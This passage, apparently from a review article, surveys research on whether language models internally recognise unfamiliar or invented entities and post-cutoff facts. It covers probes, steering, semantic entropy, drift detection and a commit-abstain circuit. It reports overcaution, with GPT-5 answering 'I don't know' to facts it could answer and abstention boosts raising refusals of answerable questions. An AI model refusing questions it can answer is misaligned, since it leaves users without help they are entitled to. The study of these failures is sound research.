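Adding a vector twice as long as the hidden state may produce a state that never occurs with ordinary text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore tests the same two features in the 2-billion-parameter model at values that occur naturally.

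Che and Li paired a question about an unknown entity with a matched question about a known one and copied a feature's value from the first to the second. Suppose a model declines 60% of the unknown questions and 10% of the known ones. If copying the value raises refusals on the known questions to 60%, the feature is enough to produce the whole difference. If it raises them to 15%, the feature accounts for a tenth of it. Che and Li reproduced the strong effect of steering, but copying either feature's natural value transferred only a small fraction of the difference. Refusals rose only when they pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond its natural range. The same kind of test was able to detect an effect for a separate refusal direction.

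The features could still be part of a larger mechanism. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones strongly increased refusals. Removing it from questions about unknown entities had little effect, which would happen if other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma, removal had a stronger effect than copying. So Ferrando and colleagues' features are good evidence that Gemma distinguishes known from unknown entities, but weaker evidence of how it normally decides to decline.

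### Forty-two famous names, forty-two obscure ones and forty-two inventions

The unknown entities in those experiments were real. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) also tested invented ones, and compared four models from the Bielik family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four kinds of entity (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka compiled 42 famous Polish names, 42 obscure but real ones, and 42 invented ones that follow the patterns of Polish names, which makes 504 questions per model. The questions about people had the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence."

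Brzezinka read the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The last token of the name gave slightly better separation, but a rare string of letters could affect the hidden states there for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

One measurement was a standard probe. The other two needed no training and came from an analogy with physics. Recalling a fact might activate a compact group of neurons, while making something up might spread weaker activity over many. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in one layer's MLP, its share of the total squared activity is

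$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The *inverse participation ratio* (IPR) and the *spectral entropy* $S$ summarise how evenly the neurons share the activity:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low entropy, and spread activity gives the opposite. The reciprocal of the IPR is roughly the number of neurons doing the work. With only four neurons, the two cases might look like this:

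| Activity | Shares | IPR | 1/IPR | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

A few neurons in a language model are extremely active whatever the input and would dominate both measures. Brzezinka therefore clipped the top 1% of activities in each layer before calculating the measures.

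For each model and kind of entity, the better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and the probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. Even the smallest model therefore represents the two groups very differently.

These numbers do not confirm the analogy with physics, however, because Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. A layer where *invented* names produced the more concentrated activity would therefore also get a high score. The measures are also not entirely label-free, because Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better measure, although the formulas themselves need none.

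### Could something other than familiarity explain the scores?

Choosing the best layer inflates the scores. In the smallest model, testing two measures at each of 32 layers gives 64 chances of a high score by luck. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels "famous" and "invented" among the athletes and repeated the whole search 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the best score stayed below about 0.71, and none matched the score for the true labels. In another check, Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. The activity measures still scored 0.93 to 0.97 and the probe 0.98 to 0.99. Choosing the best of four clipping settings did help the results somewhat. In the smallest model, clipping the top 1% worked best, and the other three settings gave best scores of 0.89 to 0.91.

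Name length is another possible clue, because the invented athletes' names were slightly longer on average. The number of tokens in a name separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones, which split names into tokens differently. For writers and musicians, it was no better than chance. Length therefore cannot explain scores of 0.95.

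The obscure names are a stronger control because they are as real as the famous ones. The activity measures separated famous athletes from obscure ones at 0.97 to 1.00, about as well as they separated famous from invented. But they also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82. If the models are equally unfamiliar with both groups, this score should be close to 0.5. Brzezinka treats the excess over 0.5 as an upper limit on the effect of the invented names' form, since slight familiarity with some of the obscure athletes may also contribute.

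In these figures, the signal separates famous names from all others much better than it separates obscure people from nonexistent ones. Jung and Gonen found that models' abstentions overlap similarly for rare and invented concepts.

Finally, Brzezinka trained probes on one kind of entity and tested them on another. Probes transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians, scoring 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on cities did much worse on people, scoring as low as 0.64. The questions about cities began with "What is" instead of "Who is", so Brzezinka repeated the test on cities and writers using "What do you know about X?" for both. Probes trained on writers then scored 1.00 on cities in all four models. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.82 on writers in the two larger models, so the difference in wording did not fully explain their poor transfer.

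### Familiar names and wrong facts

The models' answers about the same athletes showed a different pattern. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers about famous athletes. Under a strict standard, an athlete counted only if all five answers were entirely correct. A more lenient standard allowed omissions and cut-off sentences but not invented achievements.

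| Model | AUROC, better activity measure | AUROC, probe | Fully correct of 42, strict | Fully correct of 42, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model separates the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, but under the strict standard it describes none of the famous ones reliably. Typically, a small model identifies the person correctly and then adds a false achievement, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict counts are somewhat too low because the grader could also fail answers cut short by the length limit, but the lenient counts rise just as clearly.

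Familiarity therefore differs from factual reliability, and a detector of one may not detect the other. Brzezinka tested this by trying to predict which of the famous athletes a model would get wrong, with erratic results. A probe scored 0.93 in the largest model, but that comparison included only nine athletes the model got wrong. In the smallest model, under a grading threshold that split the athletes almost evenly, the probe scored only 0.58.

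*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests a reason for the gap. Texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times, but only a small fraction of those mentions include the year it opened. A model needs enough mentions of each fact to learn it, so it can be familiar with the name and still get the year wrong. The models in that study gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

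A model can also go wrong *because* a name is familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama and Chicago often occur together in the training data, so the model draws on a real association to produce a false statement. To separate such errors from those that had little to do with the subject, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject.

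In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For the most popular subjects, 34% of all answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so the probe detected poorly close to a third of the mistakes about well-known subjects.

The Bielik table may understate how much familiarity changes with model size. Telling Poland's most famous athletes from invented people is an easy test, and a score near 1.0 leaves little room for improvement. Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), used 1,200 real Polish entities at ten levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The correlation between the probe's score and page views rose from 0.35 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.57 in the largest.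 The largest model's internal states therefore seem to track how well known a name is more closely than the smallest model's do, a difference the original test could not detect.

### Comparing several answers

*Semantic entropy* detects uncertainty from a model's answers instead of its internal activity. The researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness, then groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

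$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If all five answers mean that somebody is a ski jumper, however they are worded, the entropy is 0. With three answers of "ski jumper" and two of "swimmer", it is 0.67. Five incompatible answers give 1.61, the maximum for five samples. The idea is that a model making up an answer will often make up a different one each time.

In the Bielik study, semantic entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the activity measures. It also took more computation, since the model had to write five answers and a second model had to group them. Five answers are few for this method, so using more might have improved its score.

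Brzezinka found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than the activity measures did, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But the comparison was unfair, because semantic entropy was tested on all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, while the activity measures were tested only on the famous ones. Any description of an invented athlete is wrong, so semantic entropy could have scored well just by separating famous athletes from invented ones. Brzezinka's follow-up compared the methods on the same real entities. For the largest Bielik model, semantic entropy scored 0.81 and the probe 0.76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

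Semantic entropy also misses some false answers, because a model can give the same one five times. Larger Bielik models gave more consistent answers about famous athletes, including answers with an invented detail.

### Does the model know that it does not know?

The conclusion of Brzezinka's first paper, that "Bielik knows what it doesn't know", is hard to reconcile with the models' answers if the words are taken in their ordinary sense. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the four models, 1,680 of them about people who were obscure or invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified all of them and found two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged answer. The rest were direct assertions.

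The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it does not prevent them. Given the same questions, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones.

A high probe score may also not measure knowledge of any kind, because the probe might respond to the spelling of invented names. In the follow-up, a classifier that saw only the letters in a name told real from invented with an AUROC of up to 0.79. Probes on the largest model of each of four families scored 0.86 to 0.93, so spelling could account for much of their performance, but not all of it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortcut in Gemma 2. Its probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but the length of the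 name's input embedding, which is fixed before the model does any processing, already sorted them with 83% accuracy. Many of the invented names, such as the country "Norlandia", look made up.

The probe might also pick up how often a name occurs in the training data. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia page views alone separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. This is a problem for the claim that the model assesses its own knowledge, but less so for using the probe to detect unfamiliar input, since how often a name occurred in training is close to what is needed for that.

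The follow-up has some evidence that the signal depends on training. PLLuM-12B is Mistral NeMo with additional training on Polish text. The correlation between the probe's score and a Polish entity's popularity was 0.10 in Mistral NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B. The names and their spelling were the same for both models, so the change must come from what the model learned.

Models also seem to differ in whether they use this information. Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the average difference between the hidden states for real and invented things. It separated the two perfectly, but adding it to the hidden state made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Brzezinka found the opposite with a similar direction in Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the hidden states for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing those for obscure and invented athletes towards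 "familiar" cut refusals from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent false biographies instead. Random directions of the same size produced only garbled text.

Those pushes were about 39% and 13% of the length of the hidden state, far smaller than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, though Brzezinka applied them at every token. Brzezinka built and tested the direction on the same athletes, 42 of each kind. The experiment shows that familiarity can control refusal in this model, but not that it normally does. Even in Gemma-4-12B, familiarity cannot be the only influence on refusal, because the model declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about real cities.

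In the follow-up, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers and never declined, although probes could distinguish real from invented names in all three. Many models do not turn recognition into a refusal. Whether and how a model does so depends on later processing and on training.

### Larger models

Tests of larger models have produced compatible results but measured slightly different things. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) studied yes-or-no judgements about whether a model knows an answer, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The experiments garbled the subject of a question, then restored the hidden states one layer at a time to see when the original judgement returned. In models of every size, restoring them had the strongest effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research had found that models recall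 facts about one-third of the way through. The judgement might therefore depend on what the model has already recalled, though the order alone does not prove it.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. They had Llama 3.3 write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each one as supported or not. A linear probe trained on these labels detected the unsupported items with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50 labels.

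In that experiment, the probe is applied to names the model is writing, whereas the Bielik probes are applied to names supplied by the user. The two tasks may still have much in common. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can also detect fabrications in text written by another. The probed model did not invent that text, so the probe cannot be relying on a trace of the act of inventing. It may be detecting that the name is unfamiliar, or that the surrounding text resembles passages where models tend to make things up.

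## Can a model tell events after its training cutoff from earlier ones?

An event after the training cutoff is new to a model because of its date, whereas an invented name is new because nobody ever wrote about it. The wording of a question about such an event often reveals the date, whatever the model has learned, so experiments on these events are hard to interpret.

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They collected BBC headlines from 2020, which were very probably in the training data, and from 2024, after the model's release. They put each headline into a request for more details about the news and recorded the model's hidden state at the last token. A small neural network trained on these hidden states sorted the two groups with about 80% accuracy.

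The rest of the study examined the risk of a false answer, whatever its cause. Llama 2 responded to inputs from more than 700 datasets covering 15 types of task, such as question answering and translation, and automatic measures labelled its responses as faithful or hallucinated. Networks trained on Llama 2's hidden states predicted these labels with 84% accuracy on average, before the model wrote anything. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was much less useful, because it nearly always answered yes.

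The network did not transfer well between tasks. After training on question answering, its predictions were 65% accurate on translation, but after training on translation, they were only 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than chance. Ji and colleagues also tried to predict Llama 2's errors from Mistral 7B's hidden states. On question answering, this was 81% accurate, compared with 83% using Llama 2's own hidden states. Most of the useful information was therefore probably about the question, such as its difficulty, rather than what Llama 2 had learned.

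### Reading the calendar

The news experiment has a similar weakness. News from 2020 and 2024 differs in topics, names and dates. A headline about a lockdown, for example, probably comes from 2020. Hidden states represent the words of the prompt, so a classifier can learn which words go with which year even if the model's memory plays no part. Ji and colleagues chose headlines of similar length and meaning, which should reduce the differences in topic, but individual words can still reveal the year. They report no baseline classifier trained on the headlines' words alone, so it is unclear how much of the 80% depends on the model.

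Researchers ran into the same problem with *membership inference*, which tries to tell whether an exact text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it trains on, so the simplest method calculates the average loss of a text with $n$ tokens:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But repetitive text also has a low loss, so the Zlib method divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. The Min-K% method averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, since an unseen text is likely to contain a few tokens to which the model gave very low probability.

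These methods seemed to work on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events. The pages that count as training data describe events from before 2017, and the others describe events from 2023 or later. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier only on which words each page contained, without using a language model. With at most 5% of the other pages wrongly flagged as training data, it identified 94.7% of the training pages, compared with 43.2% for the best published method. Checking only the dates mentioned in each page identified 52.3%.

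Das and colleagues did the same for seven other test sets, and each time a method that used only the text beat the best published result, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. Even a one-month gap left clues in the text. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's template.

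Most of the apparent success disappeared when there was no time gap between seen and unseen texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that Min-K% had an AUROC of nearly 0.7 on WikiMIA but close to 0.5 on Wikipedia pages that differed only in whether they had been set aside before training. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found AUROCs below 0.6 for every kind of text except code. They suggest this is because developers usually train on each document about once, which leaves little trace, and because "unseen" documents share a lot of wording with seen ones. Merrill and colleagues also found this overlap in the Pile.

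Newer methods have not changed this much. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a test from the open training data of the OLMo 2 models, matching seen and unseen texts in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.50 on it, which is chance level, as expected with matched texts. The best membership inference methods scored 0.68, and one of them was Zlib, among the oldest and simplest. Texts from purpose-built sets of maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Without the matching, AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the simple loss method's AUROC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31.

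These results show that a comparison of old and new text needs a text-only baseline or a way to control for date, and preferably both. They do not settle whether a model detects that an *event* is new, because a model can know about an election from thousands of articles without having trained on the one it is given.

### Facts that changed after training

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, approached the problem through facts that change. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026, and took the answers from Wikidata, which gives the exact dates for each holder. They call a fact *drifted* for a particular model if the right answer changed after that model's cutoff. Six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions, and the researchers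 sorted the answers into five main types:

| Type | Drifted? | Whom the model named | Example from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A former holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Somebody who had left by the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (Luis Enrique) |
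| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Somebody with no record of holding the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (Jelavić) |

"Stale recall" is a slightly misleading name, because it covers only answers that were already out of date when training ended. An answer that was still right at that point counts as "obsolete-current".

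For each model, Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the fact had drifted, using the hidden state at the first word of the answer. They put all questions about the same post in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not rely on memorising which posts had new holders.

The probes could still have succeeded by using the year in the question, since a question about 2014 cannot involve a change made after 2022. So the researchers trained and tested them again using only questions about years after the cutoff, and these covered both posts that had changed hands since the cutoff and posts that had not.

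| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The control lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. It also changed the best layer in five of the six models (from layer 10 to layer 33 in Gemma 2 9B, for example), which suggests that the first probes had relied partly on something else.

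Elbadry and colleagues say that this eliminates the calendar cue, but some of it must remain. The later the year, the more time a post has had to change hands. If a type of post changes hands $r$ times a year on average, at random, the chance of at least one change within $t$ years of the cutoff is

$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Suppose coaches change every two years on average ($r = 0.5$) and company owners every ten ($r = 0.1$). The chance of a new coach is then 39% after one year and 78% after three, while the chance of a new owner is 10% after one year and 26% after three. A rule that used only the year and the type of post could therefore rank the questions fairly well, but the study's baselines do not include such a rule. Llama 2 has the highest AUROC and the earliest cutoff, which gives it the widest range of later years. This is what we would expect if the year still helped,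 although Llama 2's probe also had many more drifted facts to learn from.

### Why measures of uncertainty missed the changes

On the same questions, existing methods of detecting errors did little better than chance. Averaged over the six models, the entropy of the first answer token scored 0.53, semantic entropy 0.54, and probes designed to detect false or uncertain answers 0.53 to 0.57, compared with 0.89 for the drift probes.

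Elbadry and colleagues explain this geometrically. The direction their probe uses is almost at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of at most 0.14, so they argue that methods based on correctness or uncertainty cannot detect drift. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. When they instead defined the drift direction as the average difference between hidden states for drifted and other facts, its cosine with the equivalent direction for uncertainty was as high as 0.60.

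A simpler explanation is that the models were usually wrong about the unchanged facts too. Across all years, Llama 2 answered correctly about unchanged facts 279 times, while the researchers classed 1,611 of its other answers about them as fabrications. A method that detects wrong answers perfectly would flag most answers about both changed and unchanged facts, so it could not separate the two groups. The comparison also favours the drift probes because only they were trained on drift labels. When the researchers trained one of the rival networks on the same labels, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

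Uncertainty is a less reliable sign of stale recall than of confabulation. The average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale answers, and the model was more confident in 31% of them than in the median correct answer. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, because stale answers tend to repeat across samples.

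A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. But some of these figures rest on very few cases, as Qwen 2.5 produced only 18 stale answers. The probe may instead be detecting how familiar the name in the answer is, as the probes for invented names did. A former coach of a big club is usually better known than someone the model has put in the wrong post.

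### What can such a probe be reading?

At best, the probe predicts which facts are likely to have changed, using information that existed before the change. It cannot detect the change itself. If two worlds are identical until a model's cutoff, and a month later a club sacks its coach in only one of them, the model has the same weights in both. The same question therefore produces the same hidden state and the same probe score in both worlds.

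There are small exceptions. A successor may have been announced before the cutoff, or the stated cutoff may be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend a few months beyond the stated date. These exceptions probably don't explain most of the result.

The forecast may be based on expected turnover. The training data show that football clubs replace their coaches often, and perhaps that a particular club does so every season. The forecast may also be based on the gap between the year in the question and the last period the model has evidence about. Language models do carry information about when that period ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 1960 there", with different years, and compared the probabilities of past and future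 verbs. On average across 13 models, "will" became more likely than "was" within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. In OLMo 2 7B, they found a single direction in the hidden states that controlled this choice, so a probe could read from the hidden state whether a year lies in the model's past or future.

Thin coverage of recent years is a third possibility. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a model's training data usually contains less about the last year before its cutoff than about earlier ones. *LLMLagBench*, which tests models on news events and scores answers from 0 to 2, gave Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. If the training data contains little about the latest holder of a post, the model may spread probability across several older names, and a probe could detect this.

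Elbadry and colleagues tried to rule out explanations based on the question alone by giving identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. They asked about posts whose holder changed between the two cutoffs, so the answer had changed since the earlier model's cutoff but not since the later one's. Across the 12 pairs, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases.

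This excludes any explanation in which both probes apply the same rule to the question. The club's fame, the type of post and the year are the same for both models, so expected turnover alone cannot produce the difference. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Each probe could have learned only how far a year lies past its model's cutoff. A question about 2025 is more than two years past Llama 2's cutoff but only about half a year past Qwen 2.5's. Llama 2's probe would then give the higher score without using any information the model has about the post.

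The test therefore does not rule out the gap in time, alone or combined with turnover, as an explanation. It also cannot separate either from thin coverage, because the later model has read more about the period in question. A text-only classifier trained on each model's labels would help to show whether the hidden states matter. If it produced the same difference between models, the hidden states would have added nothing. Some of the questions used to compare the models may also overlap with the training questions. The test sets held a fifth of the facts, or roughly 700 questions, but the comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen 2.5 used 985. Unless the researchers fitted new probes for this comparison, some of its questions were about posts whose labels the probes had already learned.

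Elbadry and colleagues interpret the direction as reflecting competition between possible holders of a post. They built a version of it from questions about heads of government. Adding a large amount of it made the model's chosen name less likely and usually made the true current holder more likely, but it also weakened many correct answers. Competition would fit well with expected turnover, because a post that has had many holders gives the model many names to choose from. However, removing the direction changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and under 10% in three other models, so the models seem to make little use of this information when they answer.

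### What models say about their own cutoff

Many models stop answering once questions pass roughly their training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* told models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Grok 4's refusals rose from 6.5% before its measured cutoff to 77% after it, and Claude Sonnet 4's reached 95%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% of questions about events after its cutoff, and the smallest Gemma 3 model tested refused 13%.

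A model may refuse a question only because it has compared the date in the question with a cutoff date. If it was trained to decline anything later than 2023, it can refuse a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 from the date alone. A question about when the actor Adan Canto died, which was in January 2024, contains no such clue. The cutoff dates that models give for themselves are also often wrong. For example, the one Grok 4 gave was about a year too early.

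A model's statements about the current date are easy to change. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a date in its instructions, then tested it with 351 different years given as the current year. When asked what year it was, the model repeated the given year 95% of the time, but its choice of verb tense matched that year in under 2% of cases.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models claimed to know with what they got right, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates and share prices. Models chose among three or four answers, and in a second version of the question they also marked their choice as known or guessed. The researchers measured accuracy only on facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would succeed on about 27% of these.

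GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. It answered "I don't know" for almost all of the later facts, but also for 46% of the earlier ones, and it picked the right answer from four options for 75% of those earlier facts. Some of these "I don't know" answers are reasonable, since picking the right share price from four options is easier than recalling it to the cent. Even so, the answer was poor evidence that a fact came after GPT-5's cutoff.

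Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed knowledge of figures up to early 2023. *LLMLagBench*, which tests models on news, found drops in the same model's accuracy in February and September 2023. The model's claims fit its knowledge of news better than its knowledge of financial figures, so a user could not rely on a single cutoff date, even an accurate one, to decide which answers to trust.

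## Why do models answer anyway, and can training change that?

GPT-5 declined questions it could have answered. The Bielik models described athletes who never existed, even though their hidden states distinguished those names from famous ones. Both mistakes arise somewhere between the hidden states and the first words of the response. Some researchers have traced the computation that leads to an answer or a refusal. Others have examined what behaviour training and testing reward, since training shapes that computation.

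### A refusal that recognition switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. The researchers represented the model's activity as features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and estimated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others. For a given prompt, this produces a graph linking the prompt's words to the model's next token.

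The main example was an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". The model learns this behaviour in pretraining, because a sentence that starts this way nearly always ends with a sport. When the question came as a user's message, the model's output was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

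In the graph for the apology, sport features made the name of a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger opposite effect. Features that are active in any user-assistant conversation feed directly into this group, so declining seems to be the default response to a question in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, and they also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

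A famous name suppresses the "can't answer" features. In the question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which made the "can't answer" features less active, and the model replied "Basketball". The known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 seem to have a similar role.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Raising the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Lowering them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical". However, raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' ordinary activity. Che and Li found the same weakness in the steering experiments on Gemma 2.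 The Anthropic researchers conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism.

They also examined a mistake that the model made without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal, and then gave a plausible title because it could not recall a real one.

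This would explain why the smaller Bielik models credit famous athletes with titles they never won. It doesn't explain the biographies of invented athletes, because a model should still refuse when it doesn't recognise the name.

A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that such features can activate for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Asking the model to play a child raised the activity of "I don't know" features, even though the model could answer the question. A feature for hard problems also affected an "unknown answer" feature.

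### Measuring how close a model comes to declining

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a *logit*, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used the logits of the first token of a response to measure how close a model comes to declining. They collected the tokens with which models begin phrases such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence" and put them in a set $A$. All other tokens form the set $C$. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ for the input $x$, the *commit-abstain margin* is

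$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

A positive margin means that the strongest answering token beats the strongest abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models did in their full responses 97.6% of the time. The residual stream is a running total, so the margin is also a sum, with one term $v_k$ for each attention head and MLP, and a remainder $\kappa$ for the initial embedding and fixed biases:

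$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

In one case, Qwen 3.5 4B received a question that has no definite answer. Components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and components in the late layers only partly offset this. When the response began, the logit of the best answering token was still 3.25 higher than that of the best abstaining token, which made it about 26 times as probable ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$), and the model answered.

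To find which components matter in general, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), to every attention head and MLP, and left the model's weights unchanged. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they tuned them twice more, once with constant pressure on every gate to open and once with constant pressure to close. The gate of an irrelevant component follows the pressure. They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open.

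They did this for ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The two groups together, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up 2% to 12% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Most models had more of the commitment-promoting components in the earlier layers. Even when the models went on to decline a question, the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers before falling sharply. When they wrongly answered an unanswerable question, it rose until about 90% and then fell too little. On average, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

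Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models have the information that a question is unanswerable, but that the correction comes late and is too weak. Tripling the output of the components that promote abstention reduced wrongly answered questions from 30% to 20%, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold increase left some questions wrongly answered.

### Does the circuit explain the answers?

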